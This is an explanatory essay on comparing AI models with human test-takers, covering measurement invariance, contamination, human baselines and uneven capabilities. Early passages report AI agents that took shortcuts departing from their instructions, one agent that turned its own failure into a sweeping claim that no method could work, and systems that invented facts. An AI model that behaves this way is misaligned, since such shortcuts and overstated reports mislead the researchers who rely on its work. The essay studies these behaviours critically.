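The geneticist Sasha Gusev keeps a list of projects for doctoral students on rotation, a trial period in which a new student works in a laboratory before choosing a supervisor. In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, he describes giving nine of these projects to two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude with Opus 4.7. Each prompt defined the quantity to estimate and the properties a good method should have, but let the agent choose the method. The agents took about 15 minutes per project, and the whole experiment cost about $60.

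Gusev writes that all 18 results would have impressed him if a student had produced them in one or two months of full-time work. He was less impressed by their originality. The agents preferred simple methods and combinations of existing ones, and they sometimes took shortcuts that departed from the instructions. In two of the 18 cases, though, an agent used an existing technique that he had not thought of, and it worked very well. The agents made many elementary mistakes, such as repeatedly inventing a setting for a common program, but they noticed the errors and tried again until something worked.

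No students did the same nine projects, so "one or two months" is an experienced supervisor's estimate and not a human baseline. Gusev will take it as a sign that AI is changing research if the number of results with an idea new to him rises from two in 18 to four in 18 the following year. That threshold may be too low, because if each result has an independent one-in-nine chance of containing such an idea, four or more will turn up about 13% of the time without any improvement.

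He also questions whether finishing a rotation project amounts to doing a rotation. A rotation is supposed to give the student enough understanding to spend years on the underlying problem and then find new ones. The agents began each session with the same knowledge as before, and when he asked what to do next, they mostly suggested variations on what they had done.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a longer and freer task. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and additional money for experiments.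 The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped them after small tests that could not show whether the ideas worked. In one run, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

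The agents could ask other AI systems for reviews, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the computing budget unused, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, used up its budget in just over two days but also failed to produce anything new.

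Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. But the forecasts they collected beforehand from 12 co-authors do not suggest a group determined to see AI fail. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering, since nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

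NeurIPS is also a demanding standard for doctoral work. It rejects most submissions, including many by doctoral students who later graduate. Nobody gave doctoral students the same six days for comparison. The result shows that these agents could not produce a good research paper alone. A new doctoral student might not have managed it in a week either, but would probably have planned better for a second week.

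Time limits have affected such comparisons before. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier test on AI engineering problems in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

### Solved and unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to look for original work by machines because specialists can tell whether a proof is correct. The First Proof project used ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answers. Anonymous experts in each field graded the attempts. Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, reports that none of the four systems in the June round matched a top human mathematician. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three from university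 groups. They also invented facts, even when told to check their references.

The headline's comparison is a little unfair because the test included only problems that someone had already solved, which guaranteed the human side full marks. The solvers had presumably also picked problems that suited them and taken as long as they needed. A mathematician with a doctorate in another branch of the subject might not have solved any of the ten. An AI system could therefore fall short of "a top human mathematician" and still do better than most people with a doctorate in mathematics. Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part, because the organisers could not rule out human help.

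Open problems bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because humans by definition score zero on them. Husain recalls that in May 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. He considers this very different from solving a brand-new research problem. The difference matters little for a doctorate, since a thesis can settle an old question or a new one. A single solved problem shows that a model can produce an original result, but not how often it succeeds.

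The Erdős result and the rejected AI papers date from within a few months of each other, so much of the difference probably comes from the kind of task. An agent that writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, finds out immediately whether a step holds, so it can fail thousands of times and keep what works. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such feedback, and they went wrong in judging whether an experiment was large enough or an idea was worth another day of work.

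### Too low as well as too high

The claim that models can do doctoral work therefore has better support in mathematics than in open-ended AI research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not produce an acceptable paper. The evidence from Gusev's projects falls in between, because the agents produced months' worth of useful student work, but only from problems he had already defined. A GPQA score does not show that a model can do any of this work. A company that calls a model "PhD-level" because of its score, and lets customers infer that it can run a research project, overstates what the model can do.

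The same label can also understate a system's ability. No physicist could match GPT-6 Astra's score across physics, chemistry and biology, and no student could finish nine rotation projects in an afternoon. A doctorate in mathematics requires a new result that interests a few specialists. Most people who earn the degree never settle a question that has been open for 80 years, so a system that has done so has exceeded the degree's requirements, at least on that problem.

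## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Someone who hears that a model is "PhD-level" and expects it to run a research project is reasoning as people usually do about exam results:

1. Among people, a high score on the test goes with some wider competence.
2. The machine scores as well as certain people do.
3. Therefore the machine has those people's wider competence.

Inferring ability from a test score mostly works for people. Someone who passes the bar exam has normally learned enough law to start work as a lawyer. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter accept this but deny that it carries over to machines. They argue that a language model that does well on the bar exam has shown it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but that this is no evidence it could counsel a nervous client.

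A test can measure more than an AI's performance on the test itself. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 ranked in the same order on 65 project-based programming tasks as they did in contest ratings, so the ratings carried some information about other work. How much a machine's score reveals depends on whether it reflects the same ability as a person's score. Testers already ask this question about different groups of people.

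### Measurement invariance

Suppose two pupils are equally good at mathematics, but one is still learning the language the test is written in. If the test consists of long word problems, the learner will probably score lower. The test then lacks measurement invariance between native speakers and learners, because equal ability in mathematics does not lead to equal scores.

To define the property exactly, let X be the test score, θ (theta) the ability that the test is meant to measure, and G the group to which the test taker belongs. The test is invariant across the groups if

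P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ), for every score x and every level of θ

The vertical bar means "given". Under this condition, once we know someone's ability, also knowing their group does not help us predict their score. The groups may still differ in average ability, because it compares only members of equal ability.

A hypothetical exam shows how the condition can fail between a student and a machine. The exam is meant to measure how well people can work out answers. Of its 100 questions, 60 closely resemble published ones and 40 are new. The student works out 70% of each kind. The machine recalls the answers to 58 of the familiar questions but works out only 30% of the new ones, so both score 70.

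| | Familiar questions (60) | New questions (40) | Total | Next paper, with 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 42 | 28 | 70 | 70 |
| Machine | 58 | 12 | 70 | 30 |

Both have earned their 70 marks, and any percentile based on them would be arithmetically correct. But the machine works out only 30% of the questions, and a student who could work out only that many would have scored 30. The test is therefore not invariant, because the same ability leads to different scores in a person and in the machine.

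This happened with GPT-3, which is now long obsolete. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how researchers trained it on multiplication problems with up to four digits. It became almost perfect on the examples in its training but struggled with new ones, and some of its correct answers came from incorrect intermediate steps. A child who got every four-digit problem right would rarely be stuck on the next one, so a high score meant something different for GPT-3 than it would for a child.

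Testers cannot observe ability directly, so to check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups, they look for questions on which equally strong members of each group perform differently. Such questions are easy to find when the groups are people and machines. OpenAI's o3 failed a contest problem rated 2000 for difficulty but solved one rated 3300, which would be very surprising in a person.

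### Questions that the model has already seen

Invariance fails most simply when the test's questions were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where many tests are freely available. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on parts of two test sets, BIG-bench and DROP. Outsiders cannot check many other models for contamination because the training data is secret.

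A little contamination can change a placement considerably. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers the rest correctly at a rate a, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

With a = 60% and c = 20%, the score is 68%. If human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the extra eight points move the model from the 50th percentile to the 79th.

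Contamination also affects tests of practical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Models could often name the file that contained a bug after seeing only the bug's description, and they did so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. A programmer new to the project would have to read the code to find the file. Margondai and colleagues also cite one estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated success rates several times over. Some of o3's large lead over o1 on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from memory.

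Like human candidates, a model can practise on past papers without invalidating its result, as long as the questions in the test itself are new to it. Researchers can ensure this by using questions written after the model's training data end. OpenAI did this for its Codeforces ratings and also searched the training data for similar problems. Prior exposure is even less likely in the 2026 olympiad and AtCoder results where the system competed before the problems became public.

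Even a new question can contain an unintended hint. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, asks what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A reader knows that people repair roofs, not trees, but a model may choose "roof" only because that word appears near "repaired" more often than "tree" does. Elazar and colleagues gave an early language model, RoBERTa, nonsensical versions of such items, which common sense could not help answer. It still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its best score on the proper items was a little over 80%, so hints could explain about a third of its lead over guessing.

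### Many attempts

A machine can also try thousands of answers, which no person has time to do. When OpenAI let o1-ioi make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, its score rose from 213 to 362.14. That moved it from around the middle of the field to just above the gold-medal line of about 360.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains how this can happen. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

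1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its chance of submitting at least one correct program is about 5% with 50 submissions and over 99.99% with 10,000. A contestant who solved such a problem would nearly always have understood it, whereas the model has mostly produced wrong programs and the contest's judging system has identified the correct one.

Under the normal rules, picking out the right program is part of the contest. o1-ioi ran its candidate programs on test inputs it had written, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and submitted from the groups that looked best. OpenAI calculated that 50 randomly chosen submissions would have earned 156 points on average. The selection method therefore gained 57 of the 206 points between random choice and unlimited checking. The system missed a gold medal mostly because it could not identify the best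 programs it had generated.

The higher score was still useful as a forecast. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a model one generation newer, which reached a gold-medal score without breaking the submission limit. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 candidates.

Extra attempts help most when there is a reliable way to check the answers. A doctor who lists 50 possible diseases still needs a way to tell which one the patient has. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the combined result of the model's ability, the version of the test, the prompting method, the computing budget and the way answers are judged. A change in any of the last four can change the score even if the model stays the same. Placing a model on a human scale also requires a similar description of how the people were tested.

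### Memory and closed-book exams

Many examiners forbid notes because they want to know what candidates have learned. A language model may have no notes during the exam either, but the exam is in effect open-book for it because it has trained on a large share of the textbooks, commentaries and model answers that a candidate might want to bring.

The comparison understates a model's advantage in one respect. Even with the web, GPQA's non-experts scored not far above guessing, because people get little use from pages they can't understand. A model's memory is like having studied the books, although it sometimes mixes invented facts with real ones.

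Whether this memory should count depends on what the examiners want to measure. If they want to know whether the test taker can state the rule about a disputed will, the machine's recall is as good as a lawyer's. But examiners often treat knowledge as a sign of experience. A doctor who can list the early symptoms of a rare infection has usually spent years examining patients and has learned to notice when a patient looks worse than the medical tests suggest. The same list from a model provides no evidence of that skill.

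### The physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft has tested its diagnostic system against physicians who could not consult references and against physicians who could, which gives a rare measure of how much test conditions matter. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and invents a plausible result if the published case doesn't include the test. Another model grades the participant's single final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

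Multiple-choice exams leave out most of this work. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, in Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

The human baseline was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or online medical sources, which was reasonable because the journal's cases are online and a search could have found the answer. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored up to 85.5% using OpenAI's o3.

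In October 2026 *Science* published a new version of the study that included physicians with access to textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives both human results:

| Version | Conditions for the physicians | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2025 | No references | 19.9% | 85.5% (best setting) |
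| *Science*, 2026 | No references | 22% | 83% |
| *Science*, 2026 | Textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |

Physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without, so the ban on references had exaggerated the system's advantage. The preprint's result could have been reported as "four times as accurate as doctors", but when physicians had references, the system was only a little over twice as accurate. Still, references closed less than a quarter of the 61-point gap. If any physicians came across the published cases while searching, the 36% score for those with references is too high.

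Other conditions still favour the machine. The physicians in the preprint spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Each physician also worked alone, whereas MAI-DxO scored 85.5% in its best setting, which ran several simulated panels of doctors in parallel and had another panel choose among their diagnoses. The panels probably made only a modest difference, because o3 scored 78.6% without them.

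The choice of doctors probably matters more. A generalist who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, but Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialists working together. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on who would otherwise see the patient. The 36% is a fair baseline for a remote clinic with one general practitioner but too low for a university hospital, though nobody has measured by how much.

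The cases also differ from ordinary medical work. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy. A doctor who looked for a rare disease in every patient with a headache would do harm in a clinic, but this test could not detect that habit. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%, a lead of 33 points, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases.

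### What a human baseline should report

Microsoft's study describes its human baseline better than most. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that most were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons. Common faults were small samples of easily recruited people, different questions for people and models, and results without a measure of uncertainty.

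Small samples are a particular problem with people because their scores vary so much. *AgentClinic*, another test of diagnosis through dialogue, compares 11 language models with three physicians. The physicians averaged 54%, with a margin of 28.5 points either way, while the models' margins were around three points. Eight of the 11 models scored within the physicians' margin, from 25.5% to 82.5%. A chart of the averages shows the physicians just above GPT-4 and below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the physicians' margin is too wide to establish either comparison.

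Statistics textbooks give the 95% confidence interval for an average as

average ± t × standard deviation ÷ √n

where n is the number of people and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For three people t is 4.30, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. For 21 people t is 2.09 and the interval extends less than half a standard deviation. Testing seven times as many people makes the interval more than five times narrower. The formula assumes a random sample, however, and a larger group of the researchers' colleagues would still be a group of colleagues.

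Giving people and models different questions can bias a comparison in either direction. Microsoft's physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the preprint's main results for the AI system cover all 304. Nori and colleagues checked the newest cases separately and found that AI systems did slightly better on them, so the mismatch had understated the gap between the AI system and the physicians. The check also makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the AI system's results, since most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

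Wei and colleagues propose a checklist covering a baseline's design, participant recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. Costa similarly asks researchers to define the population and its expertise, give people and models matching tools and time, keep repeated measurements and their uncertainty, and record whom they excluded. Following these rules makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't establish measurement invariance. The student and the machine in the invented exam above could have had the same questions, time and tools, and the exam could still have measured different things in them.

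### Humanity's Last Exam

Some tests are very hard for people but don't measure any general human ability. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another requires translating an ancient inscription from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions.

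Most people, however intelligent, would fail the hummingbird question because they have never studied bird anatomy. A scholar of Biblical Hebrew who could answer every question in her field and none in any other would score 1% if her field made up 1% of the exam. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% by January 2026, which would put it far ahead of her and probably of every other individual. This would show that the model knows something about many more subjects than any person does, but not that it reads Hebrew as well as she does. There is also no group of people who score 38.3% whose other abilities could indicate what else the model can do.

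The low early scores are equally hard to interpret. The exam's makers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8%. This selection caused much of the failure, just as the selection of GPQA's Diamond questions raised its experts' score, so o1's result did not show that it had 8% of an expert's knowledge.

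Riemer and Peter attribute the later rise in scores to developers who optimised their models for the exam. Some may have, but models also made large gains over the same period in programming contests with new problems, which nobody could have prepared them for specifically, so general improvement probably explains much of the rise. The exam's makers claim less for it than its name suggests. They write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself imply that a model could do research on its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns more generally that outscoring people on a test named after an ability does not mean surpassing them in that ability.

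### When equal scores are enough

Defenders of human comparisons can reply that strict invariance is too much to ask, because people and machines find many of the same tasks difficult. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Tasks that people found easier were generally easier for the models too. A test's difficulty for people is therefore some guide to its difficulty for machines, and a model that does well on a hard exam will usually do well on an easier one in the same subject.

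The same study also found limits to this guide. The larger models still made mistakes on easy tasks, and no level of difficulty was low enough for users to rely on them completely. They were also more likely than earlier models to give a wrong answer instead of declining. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. But the finding shows that a particular inference can fail even when the correlation is real. If a student solves the hardest problem on a sheet, we can safely assume they can solve the easiest one, but that assumption would have been a mistake with these models.

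Another reply is that users care about results. If a program passes all its tests or a diagnosis is correct, the customer or patient doesn't care whether the answer came from insight, memory or the best of a thousand attempts. This is right when the test consists of the work the machine will do, under the same conditions. OpenAI's GDPval comes fairly close. As Margondai and colleagues describe it, professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks that each require a finished piece of work, and professionals then compared the results without knowing which came from a machine. The best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. An employer with similar tasks can use that result without assuming that the model thinks like a human professional.

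The invariance objection is right when a test is used to judge something it doesn't directly measure. A licensing exam is an extreme case, because it samples a small part of a profession and is useful only if candidates have the rest, as human candidates typically do. A hospital would be relying mostly on direct evidence if it used MAI-DxO's 83% score to decide whether the system could suggest diagnoses in puzzling cases, but if it used the score to decide whether the system could run a ward, it would be assuming that the system has everything else a good diagnostician normally has.

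Researchers can replace that assumption with evidence by testing a system directly in its intended use. Microsoft plans such a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

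## What one placement implies when skills are uneven

Employers and universities often judge a person by one or two test scores. This works fairly well because people who do well on one test usually do better than average on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that researchers have since found it in many populations and sets of tests, and that a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

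Spearman thought the factor was a real mental capacity, general intelligence. Other psychologists think it appears because different tests draw on overlapping skills, or because learning one skill makes it easier to learn others. The dispute doesn't affect predictions from one score to another, which depend only on the correlation between the two tests.

### Predicting one score from another

A correlation, r, is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise exactly in step. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, the best prediction is

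expected z-score on the second test = r × z-score on the first test

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5 and someone scores at the 99th percentile on the first, which is a z-score of 2.33. Their expected z-score on the second is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, or the 88th percentile.

Individuals vary widely around this prediction, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87. About 19 in 20 such people would score between the 30th percentile and the very top on the second test. But a high score on the first test makes a very low score on the second unlikely. 91% of these people would be above average on the second test, and only about one in 400 would be in the bottom tenth.

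This calculation assumes that the test taker comes from the population in which researchers measured the correlation. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults, for example, but that relationship can't be used to estimate the weight of a ladder. A language model is also outside the population measured. The human correlations come from people who have similar brains and spent years at school studying many subjects, whereas a model's scores depend on the text it learned from and the tasks its developers rewarded. Its abilities may still be correlated, but the human figure of 0.5 doesn't show how strongly.

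### GPT-4's exam results as a profile

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than 30 exams and contests in 2023. The bar exam result became famous, but other results ranged from near the top to near the bottom:

| Exam | Score | Percentile | Main reference population |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 | 99th | Applicants to graduate school |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710 of 800 | 93rd | Applicants to university |
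| GRE Quantitative | 163 of 170 | 80th | Applicants to graduate school |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | 54th | Applicants to graduate school |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th–22nd | High-school students on an advanced course |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 30 of 150 | 6th–12th | Students up to tenth grade |
| Codeforces | 392 | Below 5th | Contest programmers |

GPT-4's three GRE results would not be especially strange for a person. If the sections correlate at 0.5, about one in nine people with GPT-4's verbal score would score at or below the 54th percentile in writing.

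The AMC 10 result is much odder. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and a correct answer earns six points, so random guessing would score 30 on average. A blank paper would have scored 37.5, because unanswered questions earn 1.5 points. Yet GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12, a harder contest for older students. A student who could do that would rarely do no better than guessing on the AMC 10.

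Chance probably explains part of the difference. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 36 on the AMC 10 and 48 on the AMC 12, a much smaller gap. OpenAI also extrapolated the percentiles for both contests because the organisers had not yet published them.

GPT-4's percentiles on the GRE verbal section and Codeforces compare it with very different groups of people. Most people with a near-perfect verbal score have never entered a programming contest, and many could not solve a single contest problem. The gap between the 99th percentile and the 5th therefore reflects both GPT-4's uneven skills and the difference between graduate-school applicants and contest programmers. To separate the two, a tester would need one group of people who had taken both tests.

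### Two meanings of "jagged"

Dell'Acqua and colleagues brought the word "jagged" into this discussion in 2023 with a field experiment on management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier" because AI helped the consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used "jagged intelligence" to describe how uneven the models' own abilities are. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI capabilities jagged because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

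Researchers now use the word for several different patterns. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, list five, including cases in which larger models do worse than smaller ones and cases in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Two patterns matter most for placements:

- **Unevenness across subjects** means that a model's average score is much higher in one field than in another, as with GPT-4 on the GRE and the AMC 10.
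- **Unreliability on near-identical questions** means that a model answers one question correctly and fails a slightly different version, as GPT-4 did when Shapira and colleagues made the containers in their stories transparent.

These patterns call for different precautions. If a model is excellent at contracts and poor at tax, a law firm can use it only for contracts. If the model is unreliable within contract law, someone has to check every answer. A separate percentile for each subject would reveal the weakness in tax but could fail to reveal the unreliability within contract law.

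Mathur and colleagues found both patterns in a test of creativity. They asked 30 versions of language models to give as many different ideas as possible for each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Models that produced more ideas on general questions usually produced more on scientific ones (the correlation was 0.76), but the two rankings differed. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions, and OpenAI's did relatively better on the general ones.

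The stronger models also varied more from question to question, producing many ideas for some and few for others. Jaggedness may not fully explain this, because a model that rarely produces more than a handful of ideas has little room to vary, and some questions have more possible answers. Giving people the same questions would show how much variation is normal.

### How a good average can hide local errors

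Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model to explain why a system that is good on average can still be hard to rely on. Gans, an economist, imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random, and has to interpolate between them. The true answer wanders unpredictably from one task to the next, so interpolation is risky. The expected squared error at a given task is

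error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) ÷ length of the gap

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The largest error is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 in a gap of length 8. A user who cannot see the gaps cannot tell which of these errors to expect.

Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose planks sag between the pylons. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

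0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is an example of the inspection paradox, in which a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. When the known points are completely random, as in Gans's main model, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is twice what one would estimate from the number of gaps.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every error halves, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Gans thinks this helps to explain why headline scores can improve while surprising failures continue. The failures do become smaller, so a walker who accepts an average span of at most 6 metres should refuse the first bridge but cross the second, where the average span the walker experiences is 3.4 metres.

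The paradox misleads users only if test questions come too often from areas the AI knows well. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give 6.8 metres, not 5. Real benchmarks may well have this bias, because test writers and model developers both rely on well-documented subjects. But even with a correct average, a user could not tell whether the next question falls in a long gap. Gans shows that a user who could see the gaps would benefit even from an AI too unreliable to use blindly, by avoiding the bad stretches.

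Human experts have gaps too, but their colleagues can often guess where. They expect mistakes on rare cases and difficult steps. Experience with human experts is of little help if a model has gaps where no trained person would.

Gans's model contains no measurements of real systems. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looked for the same pattern in small neural networks, using an artificial game with known rules. Each board counts as low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low one switches it off, and a neutral one leaves it unchanged. The next board has a 50% chance of being high when the mode is on and a 25% chance when it is off.

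The networks learned to predict these odds with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on some constructed sequences, their predictions were wrong by about 25 percentage points. This is the full difference between the two modes, so the networks were predicting as if the other mode applied. They misread boards mostly when the total that determines the category was close to a cutoff. A random sample of games would have made the networks look almost perfect. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models fail for similar reasons.

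### The strongest models in late 2026

GPT-4's profile is more than three years old. The best models of late 2026 would do far better on nearly every exam in it, so their weak points are now different.

Work in mathematics and software shows how wide the range has become. In mathematics, models now work on problems that people have failed to solve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In software, FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades changes to a program by whether its maintainers would accept them, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a result on this test.

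For robot control, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep only its own notes and code. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports on a test by the company XDOF with real two-armed robots and 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times.

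The fourth test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models' scores, and Faisal gives separate scores for the organisers' standard set-up.

| Ability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Open problems | Riemann hypothesis proved (Claude, with a mathematician) |
| Software | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
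| Robot control | Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | 61 of 100 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Robot control | Real robot arms, 16 tasks | 41.2% of attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Novel puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Novel puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, best listed result | 97.7% (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

No human reference population has the mix of abilities in these rows. Anyone able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also unfold a T-shirt, but AI systems failed at that task 143 times on XDOF's test before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. Human exams never include such tasks because nearly everyone can do them, so a user could not have learned from an exam percentile that a model might fail at them.

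The percentages still need to be compared with how people do under the same conditions. Most adults can easily unfold a T-shirt by hand, but they would find it harder with robot arms and a camera, so people operating the same arms by remote control would be a better baseline. Similarly, maintainers reject many changes that people write, so 49.1% does not mean that Claude is half as good as a programmer.

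Skill can also be uneven within robot control. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its hole in only two of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When the model tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, it lasted five seconds because it could not produce commands fast enough. This failure is weak evidence about whether the model understood how to walk.

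These weak points are changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on the real robot arms, more than double the 19.6% that GPT-6 Astra scored two months earlier, and with 480 attempts, luck could explain only a few points of the difference. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least four times in five grew from 25% to 43% in three months, compared with a gain of eight points over the previous year. An employer can usually rely on an adult's old exam result because an adult's abilities change slowly, but a model's profile can be out of date within a few months.

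### Test conditions and apparent unevenness

Some of the unevenness comes from how testers run the models. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a jagged profile. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the test had held the model back. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move, as if a chess player had to forget the plan each turn.

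GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with two settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times the other published score, 7.8%, but OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling. OpenAI's own baseline must therefore have been close to 13%, so the settings probably do not explain the whole gap between the two scores.

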